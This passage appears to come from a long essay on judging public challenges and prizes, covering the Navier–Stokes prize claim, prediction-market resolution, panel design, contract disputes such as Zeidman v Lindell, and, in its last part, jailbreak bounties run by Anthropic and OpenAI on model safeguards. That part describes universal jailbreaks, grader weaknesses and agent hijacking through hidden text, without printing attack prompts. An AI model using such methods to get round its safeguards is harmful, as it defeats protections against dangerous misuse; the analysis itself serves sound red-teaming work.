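The institute doesn't accept submissions or respond to requests for recognition, so a claimant can't start the process by announcing a proof. These steps make it unlikely that the institute will pay for a wrong proof, but they don't oblige it to pay for a correct one. Still, it would be embarrassing to refuse a prize for a theorem that mathematicians had accepted and used for years. Concern for reputation restrains the institute more than it restrains vjeux, because so many experts will already have given their opinion of the proof.

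The Navier–Stokes claim shows that announcing a proof does little to settle whether it has won a prize. The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The official description offers four statements to prove. Two say that the flow always stays smooth, and the other two, labelled C and D, say that it can break down when an outside force is allowed to push the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims to prove both C and D. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and one of the company's own models wrote and checked the Lean version. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

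Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the Navier–Stokes problem as solved. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". According to Hindustan Times, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Even if a journal had published the proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute couldn't have awarded the prize before September 2028.

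The institute had awarded no prize for either Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis by late November 2026. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying BBC News, reports that mathematicians hadn't verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann one. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI реши задача на 90 години*, experts think the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper is technically correct but struggle to learn anything from it. This could be a problem because the rules rely on mathematicians to examine a proof for two years, and few may want to read this one. The rules also don't mention AI, as Port notes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

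The decision is also harder because OpenAI's proof depends on the outside force. Scientific American says the problem is solved as written, but many experts imagined it without the force and may feel that the proof uses a loophole. The Clay rules allow a small award when a counterexample depends on a special case and the underlying problem remains open, but this doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, where a disproof counts as much as a proof. The institute would therefore have to treat the proof as eligible for the full prize, or use its discretion to rule that it doesn't satisfactorily answer the official question. On 20 November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper that claims a breakdown without any force, but they hadn't yet released the data needed to check a key step. If both proofs hold up, the institute can split the prize or include people whose earlier ideas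 made the solution possible.

Few entrants could wait two years for $50,000. But the sceptic could publish a winning entry and give the public two weeks to look for errors before the adjudicator signs the certificate.

### The people who settle prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and a person or company called the resolver declares whether it did. A resolver could also decide whether an entry has won a public challenge. Resolvers work quickly, and the large platforms have little reason to favour one challenger because they handle many questions.

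Prediction platforms' most common failing as judges is to follow the wording of a question when many people expected them to follow its spirit. Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025. 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that Kalshi and Polymarket both ruled that people who had bet on "AI" didn't win, because the architects are human. Users had spent more than $6 million on that outcome on Polymarket alone. The ruling is defensible, but a question that named the possible answers more carefully would have prevented the argument.

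A market may still leave the decision to a single judge. In Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a question about Taelin's puzzle, the person who wrote the question decides what counts as an external tool by "my best judgement". Manifold itself resolves another question, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, about a bet on how fast AI would progress. A challenger who wants to rely on a market should check who resolves the question.

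Markets also give more people a financial interest in the judge's decision. When Surge AI checked Alexander's bet again in January 2024, traders had estimated a 62% chance that Chen would grant the win that year. Chen found that the best model got two of the five prompts right, and some traders responded with abuse. A judge with little at stake may start to consider how many people a decision will anger.

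Alexander later avoided that pressure by keeping the terms of a bet secret so as not to bias the result. He says in *Open Thread 446* that he won $250,000 betting on whether polls of superforecasters would shift over two years towards the theory that COVID came from a laboratory. A public challenge can't keep its terms secret, because entrants need to know how to win.

The cost of human judges depends mostly on how much they have to read. Suppose three reviewers each spend 15 minutes on each of 20 machine fixes and 20 human ones. That is 30 hours of work per entry, or $3,000 at $100 an hour. Reviewing 50 entries would cost $150,000, three times the prize. If the automated tests come first, only about one mediocre system in 50 will reach the reviewers. For a prize of this size, the options compare roughly as follows.

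| Adjudicator | Cost | Speed | Independence of the challenger | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test program or proof checker | Low, once somebody has written it | Minutes to hours | High, if the program is fixed before the test | It measures something other than the claim |
| The challenger alone | Almost nothing | Days | None | The standard shifts to suit the challenger |
| A panel the challenger picks | About $3,000 an entry | Weeks | Low | Its members share the challenger's opinions |
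| A panel both sides pick | About $3,000 an entry, plus time spent on choosing it | Weeks | High, if the third member is neutral | The sides can't agree on the third member |
| A standing outside body | Depends on the body's fees | Weeks to years | High | It declines the job or takes too long |
| A prediction-market resolver | Low | Days | High, but traders care about the verdict | It follows wording that missed the point |

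### Building a panel

For the bug-fixing prize, a panel that both sides pick is worth the extra trouble. The sceptic names one reviewer, the entrant names another, and those two name the third, who chairs the panel and signs the certificate for the escrow holder. If either side fails to name someone within a week, or the two reviewers can't agree on a third, an outside body named in the rules appoints the missing reviewer. Otherwise, a sceptic who expected to lose could refuse to take part.

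In a public challenge, naming the third reviewer has to wait until an entry passes the automated tests. If several entries pass, the same third reviewer should judge them all so that the standard doesn't change. Later entrants will have had no say in choosing the reviewer, but they should be able to object if the reviewer has a conflict of interest.

Suppose the prize depends on one doubtful fix, and each of three reviewers, judging independently, has a 90% chance of being right about it. All three will be right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, and exactly two will be right 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3% of the time. The majority will therefore be right 97.2% of the time.

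If one reviewer always sides with the challenger, a deserving entrant needs the votes of both the others and wins only 0.9² = 81% of the time. An undeserving entrant wins only if both the others are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. Most entries to a difficult challenge are undeserving, so this biased panel could have a better record than a neutral one before a deserving entrant came along.

| Panel | A deserving entrant wins | An undeserving entrant loses |
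|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 90% | 90% |
| Three neutral judges | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Five neutral judges | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Two neutral judges and one who always backs the challenger | 81% | 99% |
| One neutral judge and two who always back the challenger | 0% | 100% |
| One neutral judge and one who always backs each side | 90% | 90% |
| Three neutral judges who must all agree before anyone wins | 72.9% | 99.9% |

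If both sides name loyal supporters, the two votes cancel out and the third reviewer decides alone. The panel is then no more accurate than a single neutral judge, but it is still fair, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on choosing the third reviewer. Requiring a unanimous vote gives a reviewer who backs the challenger a veto, even though it may look like a sensible precaution against paying for a bad entry.

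The 97.2% figure also depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose 5% of cases contain an ambiguity that misleads all three, and their other mistakes are independent. If each reviewer is still right 90% of the time overall, the majority is right only about 94% of the time. A clearer rule would help with the ambiguous cases, but a larger panel wouldn't. Reviewers should also vote before they discuss the entry, so that one confident person can't lead the others into the same error.

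Small error rates add up when reviewers rule on every fix. A system with exactly 15 good fixes wins only if the panel accepts all of them. Three neutral reviewers would accept all 15 about 65% of the time. If one reviewer always voted against the system, that would fall to 4%. The sceptic can allow for honest errors by putting the junior programmers' fixes through the same review before setting the pass mark.

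Blind review is the best protection against a biased reviewer. If the machine's fixes are mixed with human ones, as proposed in the bug-fixing rules, a reviewer who wants the machine to fail can't tell which fixes to reject. A reviewer who rejected everything would be easy to detect, because the human fixes would be rejected too. The adjudicator would have to put all the code in one format and remove the comments, because AI systems often have a recognisable style. First Proof's referees also judged blind, but they knew that all the proofs came from AI systems.

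The adjudicator could also slip in 20 fixes that experts already know to be good or bad. A reviewer who judges 18 of them correctly scores 90%, but with so few examples their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A test of this size can therefore identify a very inaccurate reviewer but can't reliably detect a slight bias.

Before joining the panel, reviewers should disclose any paid work, shares, joint projects or close friendships that connect them to the sceptic, the entrant or the company whose model the entrant used. The company matters even if it has nothing to do with the entry, because it would gain from the publicity if its model won. A strong public opinion on the claim needn't disqualify a reviewer named by one side, but it should rule out the third reviewer. All three should receive the same fee whatever they decide, and neither side should promise them more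 work until the challenge is over.

Each reviewer who rejects a fix should say in writing which part of the pass rule it failed to meet. Surge AI's raters gave this kind of reason when they explained that the llama's bell was on its rump and not its tail, and Alexander could check the picture for himself. An entrant who learns only that two reviewers voted no has little to check. If the reviewers wrote that the seventh fix would crash on an empty file, the entrant can run it on one and see whether they were right.

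## Disputes, rule changes and the courts

An entrant who can show that the reviewers misjudged the seventh fix needs someone with the power to overrule them. If the rules don't name anyone, the entrant has to go to court, which will first ask whether the challenge was a binding promise.

### When an offer binds the challenger

The best-known answer comes from an English case about a rubber ball filled with carbolic acid. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its ball three times a day for two weeks, as directed. The advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 with a named bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a ball, used it for about two months and caught influenza. The company first ignored her claim, then said that to guard against fraud she would have to use the ball at its office under supervision,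 a condition that was not in the advertisement.

In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), the Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay. The company argued that its advertisement was a boast nobody should take literally, but the judges thought the deposit showed that the offer was serious. They held that an offer to the whole world becomes a contract with anyone who meets its conditions, and that Carlill didn't have to tell the company beforehand that she accepted. The advertisement didn't say how long the protection lasted, but this didn't excuse the company from paying, because Carlill was still using the ball when she fell ill and so was covered on any sensible reading.

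The deposit helped Carlill as evidence of what the company meant, but it wasn't an escrow. The advertisement included no instruction for the bank to pay anyone, and £1,000 would have covered only ten winners. By the same reasoning, an AI challenge with a stated sum, a deadline and an official test looks much more like a promise than a boast, even in a social media post.

### The "Prove Mike Wrong" contest

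The parties to a binding challenge can still disagree about what it promised. Mike Lindell, the founder of the bedding company MyPillow, said he had internet data captured during the November 2020 US election, and that it proved China had interfered. In August 2021 his company Lindell Management held a symposium in South Dakota and offered $5 million to any attendee who could prove that the data wasn't from the election. Publicity for the event promised "packet captures", which are recordings of the small units of data that computers send over a network. Experts can check whether a capture is genuine because it includes the packets' addresses and times.

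In *Petition for Order Confirming Arbitration Award*, Zeidman (2023) gave the court the contest rules, which never mention packet captures. The rules required an entrant to prove that the data "unequivocally does NOT reflect information related to the November 2020 election". Three judges picked by Lindell would decide whether an entry proved this "to a 100% degree of certainty". The company's decisions were final, and it could resolve any ambiguity in its "sole discretion". But the rules required binding arbitration for every dispute.

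Robert Zeidman, a software developer with 45 years' experience, saw these rules only after travelling to the event. He told friends he was unlikely to win because Lindell must have had experts vet the data before risking $5 million. Experts had vetted it, but they had protested that it wasn't the packet data they expected, and one later testified that he had advised Lindell to call off the contest.

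The American Arbitration Association's *Reasoned Decision and Final Award* (2023) describes the 11 files that Zeidman received, including a silent video of someone working on source code, a list of internet addresses, a diagram of voting machines and a large spreadsheet that mentioned the candidates. Three others could supposedly be opened only with a program that the organisers hadn't supplied with the contest files. Zeidman submitted a 15-page report concluding that the files contained no packet data and nothing related to the election.

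Two of the contest judges had technical backgrounds, and the third was Lindell Management's lawyer, who said he had written the rules. The judges rejected Zeidman's entry, and he took the case to arbitration.

### What the arbitrators and the courts decided

Both sides agreed that the arbitrators should decide for themselves whether Zeidman had won. Lindell Management could have argued, perhaps unsuccessfully, that the rules left the decision to its judges' "professional opinion" and that the arbitrators should ask only whether the judges had been honest and reasonable. It didn't, so the arbitrators owed the judges' verdict no deference.

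The case depended on the meaning of "related to". Lindell Management argued that data was related to the election if it was about the election in any way, for example if it named the candidates. The arbitrators replied that a newspaper article would then qualify, and the contest "would not really be a contest at all". They read the rules as requiring data from the election process itself. Lindell and his experts had said this would be packet data, so the arbitrators concluded that data in any other form couldn't be from the election. In April 2023 they unanimously awarded Zeidman the $5 million.

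The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Confirming Arbitration Award* (2024) upheld the award despite doubts about the arbitrators' reasoning. Judge John Tunheim called the rules a "poorly written contract". He accepted that the data had to come from the election process, but thought it "quite a leap" to say that only packet captures qualified. He suspected that the arbitrators had relied on evidence outside the contract, such as Lindell's publicity. Minnesota law forbids this when a contract is unambiguous, as both sides and the arbitrators had said this one was. But a court can't overturn an award merely because the arbitrators made a legal error, even a serious one.

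The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, reversed him in July 2025 in *Robert Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC* (Loken, 2025). The court accepted that judges must normally leave arbitrators' mistakes alone, but held that these arbitrators had gone further by stating Minnesota's rule against extrinsic evidence and then ignoring it. It found that they had in effect rewritten the contract by requiring packet data. "Fair or not," Loken wrote, "agreed-to contract terms may not be modified".

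*Arbitration for Thee, But Not for Mike Lindell*, a post on the law blog Credit Slips, argues that the appeals court replaced the arbitrators' judgement with its own. Three arbitrators and a district judge had read the supposedly unambiguous words differently from the appeals court. Lindell Management had written the arbitration clause. Zeidman's lawyer said in the Washington Examiner's *Court annuls $5 million Mike Lindell payment in election data case* that Lindell had appointed one of the three arbitrators. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify 'Manifest Disregard'* (2026) quotes an earlier Supreme Court ruling that an arbitrator's reading of a contract holds "however good, bad, or ugly".

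This criticism is persuasive. People who choose arbitration accept some risk of a wrong answer in return for a final one, and the arbitrators were at least trying to interpret the rules. But the appeals court was right that the requirement for packet data came from outside the rules, and the award depended on that requirement. The arbitrators noted, for instance, that nobody knew who had added material to the spreadsheet or whether it summarised genuine data. That is a good reason to distrust the spreadsheet, but it doesn't prove "unequivocally" that the contents had nothing to do with the election. Once the arbitrators required packet data, they didn't need that proof, because the format alone was enough to rule the file out.

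### Back to the arbitrators

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, and Zeidman asked the district court for a new hearing before the same arbitrators. Lindell Management replied that Zeidman had "no viable theory" left, according to Law&Crime's *'Prove Mike Wrong' challenger still wants to be heard*. Three years earlier, Lindell Management (2023) had itself petitioned the court to cancel the award and order a rehearing.

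Tunheim granted Zeidman's request on 12 August 2026, five years after the contest. His order, summarised in Transnational Dispute Management's *In Re Lindell Management LLC Litigation* (2026), cancels the award and returns the dispute to the original arbitrators, who must reconsider it in line with the appeals court's decision and could still rule for either side. Law&Crime's *Judge gives engineer one more shot to 'Prove Mike Wrong'* reports that he sent it back because the arbitrators could reasonably interpret the rules in several ways without using extrinsic evidence.

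Tunheim's reasoning also gives Zeidman a difficult choice about whether to argue that the rules are ambiguous. In 2024 Tunheim wrote that a contract is ambiguous if its language reasonably allows more than one interpretation. If Zeidman now argues that the rules are ambiguous, the arbitrators may be able to consider the publicity about packet captures, which would help him. But the rules let Lindell Management resolve any ambiguity as it likes. The arbitrators said in a footnote to their first decision that the company would have to use this power reasonably, and that treating anything about the election as election data would be unreasonable. Zeidman would need the arbitrators to keep that view and the courts to accept it.

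Another sentence in the rules, which could have mattered even more, limits all awards to "actual third-party, out-of-pocket costs" where the law permits. Read literally, it would let an entrant who proved in arbitration that he had won recover expenses such as air fare, but not the prize. The rules also allow arbitrators to award the same damages as a court, and none of the rulings discusses the limit. Still, an entrant should check for a limit like this before spending months on a challenge.

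Arbitrators therefore made the decision instead of the judges Lindell had picked, but they still had to apply the wording his lawyer had written. An entrant who can't change the rules should at least get written definitions of the crucial terms before entering.

### One publication or six

A German case was decided on an even smaller point of wording. In 2011 Stefan Lanka, a biologist who denies that the measles virus exists, offered €100,000 for a scientific publication that proved its existence and determined its diameter. David Bardens, a doctor, sent him six papers. When Lanka refused to pay, Bardens sued.

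The regional court in Ravensburg appointed an expert, who concluded that Bardens's six papers together proved that the measles virus exists. In 2015 the court ordered Lanka to pay. The higher regional court in Stuttgart reversed the decision the next year. It held that whoever offers a reward may set the conditions, and that Lanka had asked for the proof in a single publication. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused a further appeal. Bardens lost only because his proof relied on six papers instead of one, but some people have cited the outcome as a ruling that the virus doesn't exist.

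The condition was easy to misread because the German word "eine" can mean "a" or "one". Requiring a single publication is also a strange way to test whether a virus exists, since a scientific case is usually built up over many papers, but Lanka was free to set that condition. The courts interpreted his offer themselves instead of leaving its meaning to him, which gives entrants some protection. This didn't help Bardens, because the Stuttgart court read the condition literally, as requiring a single publication.

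Under the German civil code, the form of the offer also affects who decides whether someone has met its terms. An ordinary public reward is due to anyone who does what the offer asks, and a court can determine whether they have. In a prize competition, which must set a deadline for entries, the judge named in the announcement decides whether an entry qualifies, or the challenger does if the announcement names nobody. That decision binds the entrants, so when no judge is named they have accepted the challenger as judge, perhaps without realising it.

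### A disqualification after the deadline

In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook and its partners offered $1 million in prizes for software that could tell manipulated videos from real ones. The contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and closed at the end of March 2020. Before Facebook announced the winners in June, the organisers disqualified a leading team, All Faces Are Real, over the outside videos it had used to train its system.

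The team said on Kaggle's forum that the videos met the rule on outside data, which had to be publicly available to all entrants. The organisers relied on a different rule in the winners' documentation requirements, about permission from people who appeared in a team's materials. They asked for permission from the individuals in the videos. The team replied that the videos carried a licence allowing commercial use, that it couldn't identify everyone in them, and that it hadn't realised the documentation rule covered public training data.

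Facebook had a legitimate concern, since people who post videos under an open licence may not have asked everyone who appears in them for permission. The team's reading of the rules was also understandable, because few people would look for a limit on training data in a section about documentation. But the disagreement arose too late for the team to change its entry. If the rules had required teams to list their outside data a month before the deadline, and the organisers to raise any objections within two weeks, the team could have retrained its system without the disputed videos.

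### Clauses that settle these questions early

The pass rule for the bug-fixing prize has a similar problem. It allows the system "no internet access", but an entrant's harness can reach most leading models only over the internet. The sceptic meant to stop the system from looking up answers, but read literally, the rule excludes almost every leading commercial model. After an entrant's system had fixed 16 bugs, the sceptic might rely on that literal reading to avoid losing $50,000. Even if the sceptic's announcement had said that commercial models were welcome, an arbitrator in Minnesota who found the rule unambiguous couldn't take that into account.

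The formal rules should prevail over publicity, because otherwise nobody can be sure which posts and interviews count. But the challenger should copy into the rules every factual promise that might persuade someone to enter, such as what data entrants will receive. The rules should also let the adjudicator and the arbitrator consult the publicity to interpret a term, even one that looks clear, a permission Zeidman's arbitrators lacked.

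Answering questions about the rules before the test is easier than arguing about the rules afterwards. Anyone should be able to ask the adjudicator what a rule means, and everyone should see the answer. A prospective entrant could have cleared up the point about internet access with a one-line question.

Some ambiguities will go unnoticed until an entry depends on them. Courts in many countries read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which gives challengers a reason to write clearly. This rule works when an entrant is in dispute with the challenger, but not when two entrants are competing for the same money, as choltha and ismellpillows were in Taelin's smaller contest, because a reading that favours one would take the prize from the other. The adjudicator should therefore first ask what a reasonable entrant would have understood when the challenge opened, and favour the entrant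 only if the dispute is with the challenger and both readings are equally reasonable.

Changes to the rules need similar limits, or a challenger with powers like GSMA's could make the test harder to pass after seeing a good entry. The law gives entrants only partial protection. In Germany, a challenger can withdraw a public reward until somebody has completed the task, though setting a deadline normally waives that right. Many American courts protect someone who has started to perform, but not someone who is still preparing, and it isn't obvious whether three months spent building a harness counts as performance. The rules can remove this doubt by fixing the pass rule as soon as the first entrant registers, except in emergencies such as a leak or a test that becomes dangerous.

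The scope of an appeal should depend on who made the first decision. Zeidman won his award because the arbitrators examined all 11 files themselves. He would have been much less likely to win if they had asked only whether Lindell's judges had acted reasonably. A full review makes sense when the challenger picks the judges. When both sides have picked the panel, as in the bug-fixing prize, the arbitrator has less reason to repeat its technical work and can focus on what the rules mean and whether the panel followed them.

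The cost of an appeal can decide whether anyone brings one. In Zeidman's arbitration, the administrative charges alone were $16,175, and the parties also had to cover the arbitrators' fees and their own lawyers. Those sums are manageable when $5 million is at stake. But if an appeal over the $50,000 prize costs the entrant $25,000, win or lose, it is worth bringing only if the chance of success is above 50%. If the challenger repays the cost of a successful appeal, that threshold falls to one third. An appeal decided on documents alone might cost $3,000, and would be worth bringing with a chance of just over 6%, even without repayment. Some entrants will bring weak appeals at that price, but a small deposit can discourage them.

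The following clause covers these points for the bug-fixing prize. Its seven-day limit on appeals fits the escrow terms, which give the holder ten days to pay.

> These rules prevail over any advertisement or post about the challenge, but the adjudicator and the arbitrator may use such material to interpret the rules, even where the wording seems clear. "No internet access" means that the system may contact no outside service except the registered model, which may not search the web. Until entries close, anyone may ask the adjudicator what a rule means. The adjudicator publishes an answer within seven days, and it applies to every run that starts afterwards. The adjudicator gives an unclear rule the meaning a reasonable entrant would have given it when the challenge opened. The challenger's interpretation is not binding on anyone. If two meanings are equally reasonable and the dispute is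 between an entrant and the challenger, the entrant's meaning applies. Once anyone has registered, the challenger may change these rules only to deal with leaked test material, a danger to the public or a legal order, and only with the adjudicator's written consent. No change applies to a run that has already started. If a change interrupts the challenge, the deadline is extended by the number of days lost. The challenger or any affected entrant may appeal to the arbitrator within seven days of a ruling, and the arbitrator orders the holder to keep the prize until the appeal is over. The arbitrator decides afresh what the rules mean and whether the adjudicator followed them, but overturns the reviewers' opinion of a fix only if no competent reviewer could have held it. The arbitrator decides the appeal from documents within 30 days. The challenger pays the arbitrator's fee into a separate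 account before the challenge opens. Whoever appeals pays a $500 deposit, which the arbitrator returns unless the appeal had no reasonable basis.

### The same clause in different courts

No clause can guarantee a final decision, because courts at the place of arbitration can still review the award. American courts disagree about whether they can overturn an award because the arbitrators knew the law and ignored it ("manifest disregard"). According to the law firm Fredrikson, six federal appeals courts, including the Eighth Circuit, accept this ground and three reject it. Lindell's rules named Minneapolis, which is in the Eighth Circuit, as the place of arbitration. If they had named Chicago or Dallas, where the appeals courts reject this ground, Zeidman might have kept his $5 million.

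Other countries limit arbitration differently. In England, a party can ask a court for permission to appeal on a point of law unless the agreement rules out such appeals. In much of Europe, consumer law may prevent a challenger from forcing an individual entrant into arbitration. The rules should therefore name the governing law and the place of arbitration, and a challenger who accepts entries from abroad should have a lawyer check whether both choices are enforceable where the entrants live.

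## Running a bounty on a model's safeguards

A winning entry in a bounty on a model's safeguards may include instructions for making a nerve agent, so hardly anyone outside the company can be allowed to read it. In Lindell's case, by contrast, the arbitrators could examine the disputed files themselves. A company running a safeguards bounty usually makes the claim, sets the challenge and judges the entries, and it has a good reason to keep the evidence private.

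### Anthropic's two trials

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of the same kind of safeguard. The classifiers are AI models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers, and block anything they classify as dangerous. Anthropic trained them on examples that its model Claude generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects.

In the first trial, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They received ten forbidden questions and could use any method they liked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it by Anthropic's estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak.

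The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A filter that blocked every message would have survived the trial too, so a challenger who wants to show that a safeguard works should report how often it refuses ordinary requests. Anthropic did this for an improved version. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

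The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. More people may have tried, since a chart in Anthropic's post gives 339 as the number who passed the first question. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

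Anthropic points out that entrants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those people found. Both choices were sensible for a test. If the organizer repairs a safeguard during the contest, entrants are no longer all attacking the same safeguard.

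In 2026 Anthropic reported on a successor to these filters. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is only limited reassurance, because entrants in the public test had spent about 3,700 hours when the first of them cleared all eight levels. A test of the old filters that stopped at 1,700 hours would probably have found no universal jailbreak either, though much depends on who the testers were.

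### Classing the winners

Anthropic announced the prizes two days after the public test opened. The first person to pass all eight levels would get $10,000, and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak would get $20,000. Software could identify the winner of the first prize, but awarding the second required human judgement. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote on 9 February that someone had cleared every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, the company announced that someone had found one.

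Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's method "borderline-universal" because it needed substantial changes for some questions and part of the answer to the last one. Andres Aldana passed every level with a method that Anthropic did not consider universal. Anthropic owed Senft-Grupp and Aldana nothing under the announced terms but paid them anyway, which raised the total payout from $30,000 to $55,000.

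Anthropic used its discretion generously, but the announced prizes had no borderline category, and the company alone decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. If a borderline entry had arrived before a clearly universal one, that decision would have determined who got $20,000. Anthropic and HackerOne, the bounty platform that helped to run the challenge, also described the $10,000 prize differently. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says it was for passing all levels "with different jailbreaks". Someone who finished first with a universal jailbreak would have won $20,000 under that wording and $30,000 under Anthropic's. Nobody had to resolve this, because different people won the two prizes.

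A stricter rule could have removed most of the need for judgement. Each entrant would submit one text with a gap in it, and the adjudicator would paste each question into the gap and change nothing else. But a real attacker would adapt a method from one question to the next, so this rule would miss some dangerous jailbreaks. A separate, smaller prize for methods that need adapting would cover them, provided the rules specify how much adapting is allowed.

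Another option is to let the company use its judgement only in the entrant's favour, so it could upgrade a partial win to a full one but not downgrade a full win. Anthropic included a similar rule in a draft scale, published in 2026, for rating jailbreaks that get hacking help from its models. Each jailbreak is scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it, and the sum gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic may then raise the level but may not lower it.

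Anthropic still assigns the four scores, and a zero on the first puts the finding at level 0. It would give that zero if other available tools could already do the same thing. This exemption is sensible, but an outsider can't check whether it applies without seeing the jailbreak.

### When software keeps the score

To grade the public test, Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards. If the two shared enough detail, the entrant passed the level. This measures whether the filters let the information through, but not whether it is correct. If the internal model gets a step wrong, an answer with the same mistake still passes.

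Some methods of getting past the filters also make the model less capable. In later tests, Anthropic found that some of these methods cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Guessing would score about 25%. An entrant could therefore win a prize with an answer of little use to a criminal. That is a fair win if the claim is that the filters block such answers, but it is weaker evidence about the danger to the public.

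The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Most affected entrants resubmitted. After the contest, Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. It also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because an error could have kept them from winning.

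The 0.26% figure is reassuring about the refusals, but it compares the grader with a rerun of itself, so it doesn't count mistakes that both runs make. Measuring the real error rate requires people who know the chemistry to grade a random sample without seeing the software's verdicts. If they checked 200 submissions and found no errors, the real error rate would very likely be below 1.5%.

The software around a grader can also be faulty, even when the grader is accurate. VentureBeat mentioned in its article on the launch that an interface bug had let some people advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. If the bug had still been there when Anthropic offered money, someone could have used it to reach the end and claimed to have "passed all eight levels". The adjudicator should therefore rule on the stored answers and use the progress display only to flag entries to check.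 A bug that fails to record a genuine success is harder for the company to notice, so entrants need a way to ask for a regrade.

Entrants will look for weaknesses in the scoring even when the software works. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the weakest component in the private trial "appeared to be the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards themselves". Many entrants had found ways to satisfy the grading rubric without getting much that was dangerous. A company that notices this during a bounty will want to tighten the rubric, but by then it may have seen who is about to win. It would be better to find such weaknesses in a private trial without prize money.

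### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties on its biological safeguards. The first was the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) in July, followed by the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) in September. OpenAI published two more sets of terms in 2026.

| Announced | System | Questions | One universal prompt | Several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
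| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 | No fixed prize |
| July 2026 (standing programme) | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not announced | $50,000 | No fixed prize |

Every round has had selected entrants, a non-disclosure agreement and discretionary awards, as the GPT-5.5 bounty did. Under the first three sets of terms, entrants must find a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a clean chat. An adjudicator can apply this test more easily than Anthropic's test of whether a method is universal, because they don't have to decide how much adaptation to allow.

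The task has changed between rounds, though. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others. It would clear ten questions about 11% of the time and five about 33% of the time. If the questions were equally hard, the GPT-5.5 bounty was much easier to win than its predecessors. However, since September 2025 the terms have also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. This is reasonable, because the company can act against a user whose messages are flagged. But OpenAI runs the moderation system, so an entrant may have to rely on the company to report whether a prompt triggered it.

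In 2025, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to get every question answered using several prompts. In 2026, a team that did the same could get at most a discretionary award. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a short list of set prizes, for example $5,000 for getting four of the five questions answered with one prompt and $10,000 for all five with several.

OpenAI appears not to have published results from any of these rounds. At the end of October 2026, its page for the standing programme still carried only the July invitation. Outsiders therefore don't know how many people took part or whether anyone won, so they can't use the bounties to judge the safeguards. The bounties may still be useful to OpenAI, which presents them as a way to strengthen its safeguards and not as public proof that they work. But it would have to publish the results before it could fairly cite the bounties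 as proof.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. It pays for flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks and refers people who want to attempt them to the private programmes, so only people OpenAI has selected can earn money by defeating its biological safeguards.

OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement suits a company that wants a list of things to fix, but it gives researchers less reason to report flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's teams sort the reports and may move them between this programme and its ordinary security bounty.

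### Contests run by an intermediary

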